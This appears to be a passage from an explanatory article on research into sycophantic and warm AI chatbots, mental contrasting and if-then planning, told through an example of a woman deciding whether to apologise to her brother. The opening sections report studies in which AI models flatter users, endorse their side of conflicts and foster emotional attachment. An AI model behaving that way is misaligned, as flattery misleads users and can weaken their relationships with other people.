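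Willingness fell by a *d* of roughly 0.26 after the live chat, calculated from the published confidence interval. In the experiments that Webb and Sheeran pooled, behaviour changed a little more than half as much as intention. If the same ratio applied here, the fall in behaviour would be like going from 40 apologies to about 34. This is only an illustration, because those experiments strengthened intentions instead of weakening them.

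A larger problem is that Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism, while showing substitution would require a comparison with people who had no such conversation. The critical model may have made people more willing to apologise, while the sycophantic one had no effect. They acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

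Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did compare sycophantic AI with a neutral version, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't directly contradict Cheng and colleagues, because blame and perspective-taking differ from willingness to apologise, but it makes it more likely that criticism produced part of their effect.

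*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) supports a similar reading for other kinds of choice. In its experiment, an ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. A more sycophantic version did so much less, but it did not push people further apart than a control group. The extra agreement mainly removed a useful influence. An assistant that only agrees with Ruth might leave her no less likely to ring than if she had watched television, but less likely than if she had talked to a frank friend.

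In a letter to *Science* quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the choice of people the AI models were compared with. Meng wrote that online commenters and experts may be blunter than the people someone would normally ask, who also flatter one another. Meng added that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that strangers with no stake in the conflict are a reasonable standard, because many people treat an AI as a neutral outside opinion. Their findings also held when they used the judgements of paid online workers. They agreed that nobody yet knows how the models compare with close friends.

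Meng's objection is mainly about whether AI agrees more than people do. It matters less to the experiments, where endorsement was assigned at random. But it affects what Ruth loses by talking to an assistant, since a friend who always takes her side would be no better than the assistant.

Warning users that a chatbot is sycophantic may not reduce its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment that recruited 2,800 people to discuss a dispute of their own with a sycophantic model. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others saw a longer one that also described the social harms of sycophancy. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

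Agreement can also help people act. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to a sycophantic AI reported stronger intentions to follow its advice than those who talked to a neutral or challenging one. If Ruth is inclined to ring her brother and only doubts whether he would welcome an apology, an assistant that calls her plan reasonable may settle that doubt and lead her to ring. But if she is inclined to think he provoked her, the same assistant may make her feel justified in leaving things as they are.

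Looking at what the assistant agreed with and what Ruth learned helps to tell these cases apart. She may have a sound reason not to apologise if the conversation reminded her of something her brother did that she had overlooked. If the assistant only retold her account in kinder words, she has no new evidence, and any added certainty that she was right comes from the agreement alone. She can check this by trying to describe the dinner as her brother would. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

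### Being comforted

People sometimes apologise to get rid of guilt. Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal (2022), cited by Cheng and colleagues, found that mindfulness meditation reduced both guilt and people's inclination to make amends. A soothing conversation might do the same, but the main trial of warm, companionable AI measured mood and well-being, not amends.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm. The warmest version joked, claimed to have its own feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in building a relationship. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either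 personal and emotional topics or UK politics.

People felt better after talking to the warmer versions than to the colder ones, by 2.5 percentage points on average, but the benefit shrank over the month. At the end, the two groups did not differ reliably in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimated differences were 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health.

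People who used the warmer versions, however, became more attached to the AI, reporting more sadness when conversations ended and more interest in future AI companionship, each by about six percentage points. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to like the AI less over the month but grew sadder when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will develop this pattern.

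Talking about feelings did not help either. People who discussed emotional topics finished the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people in a separate trial who had talked to the AI only once. The politics group had improved relative to these people, while the emotional group had not, so people who discussed emotional topics may have missed out on a benefit without becoming worse off. This comparison is shaky because people were not randomly assigned to the two trials. The published improvement also seems to contain an error, because the estimate is 0.09 with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.25, and an estimate should normally lie near the middle of its interval.

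The trial did not test whether comfort stops people from acting, because every participant talked to an AI at least once and the researchers did not ask people to name a step and then check whether they took it. People who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on a measure of reliance, but that measure included following the AI's advice as well as wanting to talk to it about problems, so some of the more reliant people may have been doing more about their problems. The trial does show that feeling better after a conversation is poor evidence of lasting improvement.

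For Ruth, the effect of comfort depends on which feeling it relieves. If she keeps putting down the phone because she is ashamed and frightened of her brother's reply, calming her could make the call possible. If guilt is her main motive for calling, comfort could remove that motive. Her mood would improve by the same amount in both cases, so asking whether she feels better would not show which effect the comfort had.

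When an assistant has comforted a woman who feels guilty about her brother, it is useful to ask whether she still thinks she owes him an apology and whether ringing him now seems easier. If both are true, the comfort has probably freed her to act. If the apology no longer seems urgent although nothing has changed between them, the comfort may have removed her reason to act. Her guilt may also return the next time she thinks of him, and she could then ring him or go back to the assistant for another evening's relief.

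### When talking to an AI takes the place of talking to people

Ruth might normally talk to a friend before ringing her brother, and the friend might tell her to make the call. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether talking to an AI first changes how people see a conversation like the one with her friend. They asked 592 people to name someone they would usually go to for advice, and then to discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had already discussed the situation enough (*d* = 0.26). They also expected to need more effort to make their confidant understand them (*d* = 0.18). Both differences are small, and the researchers did not check who went on to talk to their confidant.

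To look for effects on people's wider social lives, the researchers in the three-week trial divided 1,364 US adults among a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one and no AI. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than people with the neutral AI (an average of 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with other people (*d* = −0.03). The conversations were about possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so sycophancy had more opportunity to do harm than it might in everyday use.

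Three weeks may be too short for people to change their habits. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used the chatbots more intensively, used them more for companionship or confided in them more tended to spend less time with others in person. The correlations were weak, between −0.14 and −0.17 after adjustment for factors such as age and relationship status. Spending less time with others was also associated with lower well-being, and could statistically account for most of the link between chatbot use and well-being.

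The study's design cannot show that chatbots took the place of other people. Participants chose how much to use the chatbots, and someone who has just moved to a new city may turn to Character.AI because there is nobody to see. Zhang and colleagues measured time spent with other people only in the second survey, so they don't know whether it had fallen. Only 439 people (37.1%) answered that survey, and the heaviest users and those with the highest well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for measured differences, but not everything that affects who returns can be measured. The estimated effect through reduced contact was also tiny, with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in chatbot use.

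The trial is the stronger evidence on cause and effect, and it found no loss of contact over three weeks. Given the year-long study, a slower effect is still possible, particularly among people who want company from an AI as well as advice.

People might also keep seeing one another but lose patience with difficult conversations. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that habits from talking to AI may carry over into talking to people, which it calls "norm leakage". An AI answers at once, complies and holds no grudges, and someone used to that may find a sulking brother harder to bear. This is a hypothesis, although the paper cites early experiments that suggest short-term effects on social judgements.

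Feeling that she has talked enough could be good for Ruth. If she has already discussed the dinner with three friends, another conversation about it would only delay the call, and an assistant that leaves her ready to stop talking has helped her. It would be a problem if she meant to talk to her brother but, after an evening with the assistant, felt as if she already had.

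## How setting a wish against its obstacle changes commitment

After imagining herself and her brother cooking together next summer, Ruth could also ask what in her keeps her from ringing him, and imagine that just as vividly. Oettingen calls this mental contrasting, in which a person first imagines the future they wish for and then the present obstacle to it.

The technique is supposed to make people try harder for wishes they expect to fulfil and less hard for wishes they don't. The evidence for the first effect is better than for the second.

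### The four steps

Ruth can do the exercise on paper, in her head or with an assistant asking the questions.

1. She names the wish, which is to apologise to her brother in the next two weeks.
2. She names the best thing about the wish coming true and imagines it. For her this may be the relief of no longer dreading family dinners. She lets the scene play out instead of just noting it down.
3. She names the main obstacle in herself. Her first answer may be that her brother is stubborn. If she keeps looking, she may notice that whenever he sounds cold, she starts to defend herself.
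4. She imagines that obstacle: his flat "hello", the heat in her face, and the words "well, you started it" on their way out.

Researchers usually ask people to name an inner obstacle. *Mental contrasting and energization transfer to low expectancy tasks* (2023) gives the example of a student new in town who wants friends but is reluctant to approach people. Ruth has more control over her defensiveness than over her brother's temper, so naming her defensiveness gives her something to work on. She doesn't have to find a solution during the exercise; planning a response to the obstacle is a separate technique.

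The second and fourth steps take the most time, and the theory behind the technique depends on them. In the original experiments, every participant listed good outcomes and obstacles in a few keywords, but only some went on to imagine both. So a two-column list of hopes and difficulties, which an assistant can produce in seconds, is not mental contrasting.

### Why the order matters

Ruth could leave out half of the exercise. If she imagines only the summer, which researchers call indulging, nothing reminds her that it hasn't happened yet. If she imagines only her brother's cold voice and her own temper, which they call dwelling, she has no picture of what she wants instead and may keep going over the same thoughts.

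Ruth could also imagine the two in the opposite order, which is called reverse contrasting. Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter (2001), in *Self-Regulation of Goal Setting*, argue that this should not work either, because people treat whatever they imagine first as the reference point for what follows. Her defensiveness looks like an obstacle to the summer if she imagines the summer first, but if she starts with her defensiveness, the summer comes as a relief and she can enjoy it without connecting the two.

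A late-night conversation with an assistant could easily follow the less useful order. Ruth complains about the quarrel, the assistant sympathises, and they finish by imagining how things might turn out well.

### What the theory predicts

According to Oettingen's fantasy realization theory, when people see present reality as standing in the way of a wish, they feel that they have to act and consider whether they can succeed. They commit strongly if their expectation of success is high, and their commitment weakens if it is low.

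Indulging, dwelling and reverse contrasting don't raise that question, so expectations should have little influence on commitment. People stay moderately committed whatever their chances, so they try too hard for wishes that are unlikely to come true and not hard enough for wishes they could achieve.

A straight line can represent the prediction:

commitment = *a* + *b* × expectation

Here *a* is a starting level and *b* is how much commitment rises with each extra point of expectation. The theory predicts that *b* is clearly positive after mental contrasting and close to zero after the other three exercises.

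Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate their expectation of success and their commitment from 0 to 10. After indulging, everyone's commitment is 5. After contrasting, it is 2 + 0.6 × expectation, so someone who rates her chances at 9 has a commitment of 7.4, and someone who rates them at 2 has a commitment of 3.2. A group with equal numbers of both would average 5.3, and a researcher who looked only at that average might conclude that contrasting does almost nothing.

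In the theory, contrasting can change commitment without changing the expectation. Oettingen and colleagues measured expectations before and after the exercise, and their results stayed the same when they adjusted for the later ratings. Contrasting should therefore make Ruth act on the expectation she already has, even if it is wrong.

### An experiment on quarrels and other personal problems

The third of the four experiments in the 2001 paper resembles Ruth's situation. Oettingen and colleagues asked 168 female students in Berlin to name their most important interpersonal problem and rate the chance of a happy ending. The average rating was about 62%. Each student then listed four good things about a happy ending and four obstacles to it.

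The researchers divided the students into four groups. One group imagined and wrote about two of the good things and two of the obstacles, alternating between them and starting with a good thing. Another did the same but started with an obstacle. The third group imagined four good things, and the fourth imagined four obstacles.

Straight afterwards, the students rated how energised they felt. Two weeks later, they listed the steps they had taken to solve the problem and gave the dates of the two hardest. Of the 151 who replied, 92 had taken at least two steps, 6 had taken one and 53 had taken none. For those who had not acted, the researchers recorded a delay one day longer than the longest anyone else reported.

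The table shows how closely each outcome followed the students' expectations of success. A correlation near zero means hopeful and doubtful students felt or acted much the same.

| What students imagined | Correlation with feeling energised | Correlation with acting sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome, then obstacle (mental contrasting) | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Good outcomes only | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Obstacles only | 0.17 | −0.01 |
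| Obstacle, then good outcome | 0.21 | −0.05 |

As the theory predicts, students' expectations were clearly linked to how soon they acted only when they had used contrasting. Among students with high expectations, those who had contrasted acted sooner than the rest (*p* = .001). Among students with low expectations, contrasting lowered energy (*p* < .05) but did not reliably delay action (*p* = .26).

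The first experiment, in which 136 women completed sentences about a similar problem, had the same imbalance. Contrasting led hopeful women to write more plans than the other exercises did (*p* = .001), but it did not reliably lead doubtful women to write fewer (*p* = .25). The evidence for an effect on doubtful people was somewhat stronger on two other measures in the paper: how responsible they felt for the outcome and how disappointed they would be to miss it.

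The results have several weaknesses. The students reported their own steps and dates. The published comparisons between correlations use one-sided tests, and on an ordinary two-sided test, the difference in energy between contrasting and the opposite order would just miss significance (*p* of about .06). The paper also doesn't report whether the contrasting group acted sooner on average, which matters for deciding whether to recommend the exercise.

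Students who felt more energised after the exercise did not act any sooner (a correlation of −0.05), which is awkward for the theory. Oettingen and colleagues point out that solving a personal problem also depends on other people and on circumstances.

### Linking the obstacle to an action

If contrasting affects what people do days later, it must have a lasting effect on how they think. Kappes, Singmann and Oettingen (2012) proposed in *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit by linking obstacles of reality* that it strengthens a mental link between the obstacle and whatever would overcome it. If so, Ruth would be quicker to think of saying sorry when she hears her brother's cold voice.

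In the first test, ninety-seven students each named an obstacle to improving a relationship and something that would help them overcome it. They summed up each in one word, such as "jealous" for the obstacle and "distracting" (for distracting oneself) for what would help. One group then did mental contrasting, another did it in reverse order, and a third wrote about good and bad experiences with a schoolteacher.

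Next, the students had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. On the critical trials, the obstacle word appeared for a twentieth of a second before the helpful word. Recognising the helpful word faster suggests a stronger link between the two words. Students who had contrasted were faster than both other groups if their expectations were high, but slower if their expectations were low. Contrasting had no such effect on words from a health problem that the students had named but not imagined.

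In a second experiment, the researchers observed behaviour. They had students think about becoming fitter and named everyday conveniences, such as the lift, as the obstacle. One group imagined the benefits of fitness first, and the other started with the obstacle. An experimenter then sent each student three floors down on the pretext of measuring their body mass index, and a hidden camera recorded whether the student took the stairs or the lift each way.

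Among the 87 students in the analysis, those with high expectations used the stairs more after contrasting than after the reverse exercise (*p* = .03), and those with low expectations used them less (*p* = .01). Students in both exercises thought about the same things, so the result supports the claim that order matters. It also suggests that the obstacle does not have to be a personal failing, or even something people identify for themselves.

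*Mental Contrasting Changes the Meaning of Reality* reports three studies in which contrasting made hopeful people more likely to see part of their situation as an obstacle, and doubtful people less likely to. This could explain why hopeful people prepare to deal with the obstacle while doubtful people stop treating it as something to overcome.

The findings for doubtful students are less secure than they look. In the word experiment, the average expectation was 5.05 on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.33. Kappes and colleagues estimated the effect of low expectations at a rating of 1, about three standard deviations below the average. Very few students can have given a rating that low, so the estimate depends mainly on extending a straight line fitted to students with higher expectations.

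### A failed replication

A later team could not reproduce that estimate. FORRT's online atlas of replication attempts lists one attempt to replicate *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit by linking obstacles of reality*, by Milyavskaya and colleagues (2026), and marks it as failed. When expectations were low, people who had used mental contrasting did not differ significantly from people who had written about something irrelevant, *t*(306) = −0.96, *p* = .339.

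A *t* value is a difference divided by its standard error, and the number in brackets increases with sample size. Only the word experiment had a group write about an irrelevant topic, so the comparable original result is *t*(90) = 2.45, *p* = .02. The size of the effect, roughly converted to a correlation, fell from about 0.25 to about 0.05. If the original estimate had been accurate, a study as large as the new one would almost certainly have detected the effect.

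The failure undermines only the claim that contrasting weakens the link between an obstacle and its remedy in people who expect to fail. The atlas entry gives no result for people with high expectations, so it isn't evidence for or against the claim that contrasting strengthens the link for them. The test also didn't cover stair use or the steps the Berlin students took to solve their problems. People who expect to fail might still give up a wish after contrasting, but for some reason other than a weakened link.

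The replication was part of SCORE, a large programme that tested published claims in the social and behavioural sciences. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report that 80.8 of the 164 papers (49.3%) replicated. The count is fractional because the teams tested several claims from some papers. The rate in psychology was 49.0%. Across all fields, the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

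Like about half of the papers tested, Kappes and colleagues' paper failed to replicate. Tyner and colleagues warn that one failure does not prove the original claim wrong, since chance or an unnoticed difference in method can cause it. But this failure concerns the part of the theory that already had the weakest support. In the 2001 experiments, doubtful people did not reliably plan less or act later after contrasting. In the stairs experiment, they did use the stairs less, but the link between the obstacle and exercise was not reliably weaker (*p* = .11).

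### Letting go

If contrasting does help people give up wishes they cannot fulfil, that could be as useful as motivating them. The clearest case is a wish to change the past. Krott and Oettingen (2018), in *Mental Contrasting of Counterfactual Fantasies Engages People in Their Present Life*, describe a woman who keeps imagining the career she would have had if she had got a job that went to someone else. While absorbed in that fantasy, she may not apply for other jobs.

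Ruth may have a similar fantasy in which she keeps quiet at the dinner and everyone goes home happy. To contrast it with reality, she would imagine that evening and then the obstacle, which is that her brother has already heard what she said. She can't remove this obstacle, so facing it should help her stop wishing for a different dinner and turn to something she can still do.

In three experiments, Krott and Oettingen had people contrast a fantasy about a lost opportunity with reality, indulge in the fantasy, or think about something irrelevant. Those who contrasted put more effort into a new task and did better at it, whether the task was writing a get-well letter to a close friend, writing a job application, or solving Raven matrices (puzzles about abstract patterns). These tasks measure engagement with the present, which is only indirect evidence that people had let go of the past. In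 earlier experiments, Krott and Oettingen had found that contrasting helped people let go, whether or not they had been able to control what happened.

Ruth knows she cannot unsay the remark, but she can't be sure whether her brother will forgive her if she apologises. If she sets her wish to be forgiven against its obstacle and puts her chances at 20%, the theory predicts that she will become less committed to it. She might then drop the apology too, although she could make a good one whatever he replies, and may think she owes it to him anyway. When a person controls an act but its outcome depends on someone else, it seems wiser to set the act, rather than the outcome, against its obstacle. This is an inference from the theory, and the Berlin students rated only the chance of a happy ending.

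Letting go is sensible only to the extent that the expectation behind it is accurate. If Ruth's brother has returned three letters unopened, 20% may be too high, and she has good reason to turn to other relationships. If the figure comes from a bad night's sleep and a general feeling that nobody likes her, contrasting could lead her to abandon a wish she had a good chance of fulfilling. Asking why she chose 20% would help to show which is the case.

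Ruth may have another option when a task matters but her chances of success seem poor. *Mental contrasting and energization transfer to low expectancy tasks* reports that the energy people gain from contrasting a promising wish with its obstacle can carry over to an unrelated task at which they expect to do badly. If so, she could first do this with a wish she is confident about, then make the phone call.

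### Average effects on health

*Mental contrasting for health behaviour change* (2019), a meta-analysis with 1,528 participants, found that the technique had an average benefit of *g* = 0.28 for health outcomes up to four weeks later. In the invented example, this would be like a rise from 40 apologies to about 53. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.43, or from about 46 apologies to about 59.

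Five studies that measured outcomes at up to three months had a larger average effect of 0.38. The interval for those studies (0.20 to 0.55) overlaps heavily with the interval for the earlier results, so the difference does not show that the benefit grows. The result is still encouraging, since many effects of brief exercises fade quickly. Seven studies that combined contrasting with if-then plans had an average effect of 0.28, the same as contrasting overall.

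The 0.28 figure is less than half the 0.61 that Cole and colleagues found across eight studies in which people imagined both an outcome and a barrier. Their review covered a wider range of behaviour, and the higher figure is uncertain because it comes from so few studies. For a person trying to eat better or exercise more, 0.28 is the safer estimate, but whether it applies to a difficult phone call is unknown.

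An overall average also doesn't fully test fantasy realization theory, which predicts gains for hopeful people and losses for doubtful ones. People who volunteer for an exercise study probably think they have a fair chance of exercising more, so the theory would predict a positive average. But researchers could get the same average if imagining an obstacle helped everyone a little. To tell these explanations apart, they would have to report results separately for people with high and low expectations.

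### Contrasting without being asked

People sometimes contrast without being told to. Sevincer, Tessmann and Oettingen (2018) found that they do so more when they have to act soon. In one of their experiments, just imagining an immediate action led people to contrast. *Low working memory reduces the use of mental contrasting* reports an experiment in which fewer people contrasted while carrying a mental load. Ruth may therefore be least likely to contrast unprompted late at night, when she is tired and the phone call is still days away.

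Puig Rivera, Raffaelli and colleagues, in *Spontaneous Goal-Related Cognition Predicts Well-Being and Real-World Goal Attainment Across Adulthood*, examined whether people who contrast a wish with its obstacle unprompted achieve more. In one study, 95 adults spoke their thoughts aloud for ten minutes with no set topic. They also named four goals for the next ten days and later reported their progress. Raters classed 13.2% of the thoughts as wishes alone, 9.7% as obstacles without a solution, 13.2% as contrasting, and the rest as unrelated to goals.

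The researchers found no reliable link between a larger share of contrasting thoughts and more progress (standardised coefficient 0.09, *p* = .397), although they had predicted one before analysing the data. People with a larger share of thoughts about a wish alone accomplished fewer goals (−0.28, *p* = .014). When the researchers counted only thoughts about goals, people with a larger share of contrasting thoughts made more progress (0.25, *p* = .006). They had not planned that analysis, so the result needs confirmation in a new sample.

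Even a confirmed link would be hard to interpret, because Sevincer and colleagues found that being about to act makes people contrast. People who were already on their way to a goal may have contrasted more for that reason.

The raters also departed from Oettingen's original definition. They counted a thought as contrasting only if it ended in a specific solution, such as getting up half an hour earlier to exercise, and did not require the speaker to mention an obstacle. Someone who weighed a wish against its obstacle and sensibly gave it up would have counted as dwelling. The study may therefore have measured planning more than contrasting, and people may have made progress because they had decided what to do when the obstacle appeared.

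## How if-then plans link a situation to an act

Mental contrasting may leave Ruth more committed to apologising, but she still hasn't decided when to phone her brother. She can decide that with an if-then plan, which has the form "if situation X arises, then I will do Y". Gollwitzer, who also worked on self-completion theory, calls this an implementation intention. In 1993 he distinguished it from a goal intention, such as "I will apologise to my brother", which states only what a person wants to achieve or do.

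### Noticing the moment and starting to act

Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) describe an if-then plan as a way to let a chosen situation prompt an act. Ruth decides beforehand to apologize, so she doesn't have to remember the apology at a good moment and then decide again whether to make it. In *If-then planning*, Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer (2021) trace the effect to two mental processes.

The first concerns the "if". Planning keeps the chosen cue active in memory, so people notice it more readily. In experiments, people recalled planned cues better, and those cues drew their attention even when this disrupted what they were doing. Suppose Ruth ties the call to closing the dishwasher after Sunday dinner. She closes it every week without thinking, but this Sunday doing so should remind her of her brother.

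Planning also links the cue to the response, the "then" of the plan, in memory, so the response can start with less deliberation. People who have made a plan tend to respond quickly when the cue appears, even if they are busy with something else, and they don't need to form the intention again. This could help Ruth because, if she stops to deliberate with the phone in her hand, she is likely to think of her brother's cold voice. But the plan mainly helps her start, and she still has to apologise once he answers.

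Plans may also make a hard task feel less demanding. Bieleke and colleagues describe an experiment by Freydefont and colleagues in which 72 students followed a moving circle with a mouse while responding to characters inside it. The researchers measured effort from the timing of the students' heartbeats. On the hardest version, students with a plan put in more effort than those with only a goal. But each group had 8 to 15 people, and students with a plan barely differed from a third group who had only told themselves to pay attention.

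### A usable cue and a doable response

In *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026) set three requirements for a true if-then plan. The person must be able to perceive the cue, be able to carry out the response directly, and link the two explicitly. Many plans, including many that researchers have called if-then plans, don't meet all three.

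| What Ruth tells herself | What she still has to work out |
|---|---|
| "I will apologise to my brother." | When, where and how |
| "If I have time this weekend, I'll get in touch." | Whether she has time, and whether to ring or write |
| "I'll ring him on Sunday at six." | How she will notice that it is six |
| "If I close the dishwasher after Sunday dinner, then I will pick up my phone and ring him." | Nothing, if she has his number |

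The second plan uses the words "if" and "then" but is hardly better than the goal. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* gives a similar example, "If I have time, then I will study", which it says leaves the hardest decision unresolved. Ruth can always conclude that she doesn't have time. The third plan is more definite, but Ruth can't see or hear six o'clock unless she sets an alarm.

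The cue also has to occur when she can act on it. The dishwasher is no use as a cue if she eats out on Sunday, and a poor choice if friends will be in the kitchen. The response has to be something she can begin at once. "Make things right with him" is too large, and even "ring him" is impossible without his new number. If she doesn't have the number, she first needs a plan to get it, such as "If I speak to Mum on Saturday, then I will ask her for his number."

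The cue can be an obstacle as well as an opportunity, and the response can be a thought or a way of handling a feeling. Ruth might plan, "If I feel my face getting hot, then I will breathe out and let him finish." This cue is usable because she can feel it, even though nobody else can see it.

It is less clear how specific the cue must be. Bieleke and colleagues describe a study in which 133 British office workers received sheets for planning how to stay active. One sheet listed ten specific obstacles, such as a closed gym, and another listed only a general one, being tempted not to exercise. Two months later, workers who had made plans with either sheet reported more activity, while the comparison group reported less. The general version may have worked because feeling tempted is easier to recognise than "having time".

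### How large the effect is

Early estimates of the benefit of if-then plans were high. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) pooled 94 independent tests and found an average benefit of *d* = 0.65. Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Changing behavior using the model of action phases* (2020) combined earlier meta-analyses and found an overall figure of 0.54.

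*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), the largest meta-analysis of if-then plans, pooled 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66 on thinking, feeling and behaviour. According to the Behavioral Scientist's summary of the paper, the overall average was 0.36, and the average for behaviour was 0.27, the bottom of the range. If-then plans seem to change how people think and feel more than what they do.

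Even these figures may be too high, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that don't. Statistical methods for correcting this bias disagree. Trim-and-fill, which uses the lopsidedness of the published results to estimate how many weak ones are missing, left the overall average almost unchanged at 0.35, whereas a stricter Bayesian method reduced it to 0.15. Research on children has the same problem. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) found an average of *g* = 0.31 across 52 comparisons, but one correction lowered it to 0.15 and another raised it to 0.38.

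Melum and Martiny-Huenger pooled 12 comparisons in which adults made strict if-then plans to eat more fruit and vegetables. The control groups were also encouraged to eat more, so the comparison isolates the effect of the plan. People with plans reported eating 0.29 more portions a day, a standardised effect of 0.20. All the studies relied on what people said they had eaten.

The table converts these estimates into the invented example, in which 40 of 100 people apologise without help.

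| Source | What it covers | Effect | Apologies out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* | 94 tests | 0.65 | 68 |
| Keller and colleagues | Earlier meta-analyses combined | 0.54 | 64 |
| Sheeran and colleagues | 642 tests, all outcomes | 0.36 | 56 |
| Sheeran and colleagues | Behaviour only | 0.27 | 52 |
| Melum and Martiny-Huenger | Fruit and vegetables | 0.20 | 49 |
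| Sheeran and colleagues | All outcomes, strictest correction | 0.15 | 47 |

For an act in everyday life, it seems fairer to expect an effect between 0.15 and 0.3 than one of 0.65. That would mean roughly 7 to 13 more apologies per hundred people, which is still worthwhile for a minute's work.

Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects when plans had an if-then format and when people were highly motivated. The average effect for the if-then format was 0.43, but Melum and Martiny-Huenger point out that this figure is weighted towards laboratory studies, where researchers gave participants ready-made plans. People who write their own plans may write worse ones. The finding about motivation suggests that a plan can't make up for a lost reason to act. If an evening of comfort has left Ruth feeling that she no longer owes her brother an apology, closing the dishwasher may remind her of a call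 she doesn't want to make.

### Rehearsing the plan and rehearsing the success

Effects were also larger when people rehearsed their plans. *Implementation Intentions*, design consultant Chou's guide to the research, gives average effects of 0.45 for plans rehearsed at least once and 0.33 for unrehearsed plans. These averages come from different sets of studies, so the gap doesn't show that rehearsal caused the larger effect.

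Rehearsing a plan is different from rehearsing success. To rehearse her plan, Ruth repeats the sentence a few times and imagines the dishwasher door clicking shut, her hand reaching for the phone and her brother's name on the screen. To rehearse success, she imagines him forgiving her. She could describe either as "visualising the call", but only rehearsing the plan gives her practice in connecting the situation with the act. The forgiveness scene starts after the point where she is likely to falter, and it lets her enjoy the result before she has done anything.

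### What happens outside the laboratory

In a cervical screening trial described in the Behavioral Scientist, some women at a rural medical practice in England wrote down when, where and how they would make an appointment, in response to a planning prompt. Within three months, 92% of them had attended screening, compared with 69% of the control group. The trial included only 114 women, who were already highly motivated, and only half of those who received the questionnaire had returned it.

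A much larger trial found a far smaller effect. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, callers asked registered Democrats whether they meant to vote, then at what time, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Official records covering 287,228 people showed turnout of 43.8% among those assigned to receive a call and 42.9% among those who were not. Many people in the first group never picked up, and the estimated effect on those the callers reached was 4.1 percentage points. But the control group received no call, so some of that effect may have come from the reminder rather than the plan.

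Planning can also have no effect. In 2016, researchers randomly assigned 877 members of a Midwestern US gym to one of two online forms. One group ticked the days and times at which they would exercise over the next two weeks, and could receive calendar invitations for those slots. The other group ticked the times at which they had exercised over the past two weeks. According to the gym's entry records, the planners then came 2.3 times on average and the others 2.6 times. The trial was large enough to rule out an increase of more than 2%.

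The members had taken the exercise seriously, and were more than twice as likely to come on a day they had planned as on one they hadn't. They seem to have planned visits for days when they would probably have come anyway, or to have swapped an unplanned visit for a planned one. A trial that measured only whether people kept to their plans would have made the prompt look successful.

The result counts against the belief that a calendar entry is enough, which matters because a calendar entry is the easiest kind of plan for an app to produce. It doesn't directly test if-then plans in the strict sense, because ticking "Tuesday, 6 pm" gives a person no cue to notice.

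Exercise is also something people repeat, while an apology is usually a single act, like a vaccination or a vote. Planning prompts have a better record with single acts. But when researchers tested a prompt for flu vaccination, it helped at sites where the clinic ran for one day and made no difference where it ran for several. Ruth can apologise on any day, so her situation may be closer to that of people with several clinic days to choose from. Choosing an occasion that won't come again soon, such as the evening before her brother's birthday, might help.

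### Adding a plan to mental contrasting

Mental contrasting with implementation intentions (MCII) ends the contrasting exercise with an if-then plan whose "if" is the obstacle. Its popular form is WOOP (Wish, Outcome, Obstacle, Plan). Ruth's obstacle was her urge to defend herself when her brother sounds cold, so her plan might be, "If he sounds cold, then I will say that I was wrong to say it."

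The two parts could complement each other, because the plan supplies the response that contrasting leaves open. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) pooled 24 comparisons with 15,907 participants and found an average benefit of *g* = 0.336, equivalent to going from 40 apologies to about 55. After trim-and-fill, the average was 0.242, or about 51 apologies. This is no larger than the averages for either technique alone, though two studies that compared them directly found that the combination worked better. Only one comparison concerned relationships. It involved 80 students with romantic partners and found an effect of 0.61, with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.06, so it gives little indication of how much the exercise would help with a brother.

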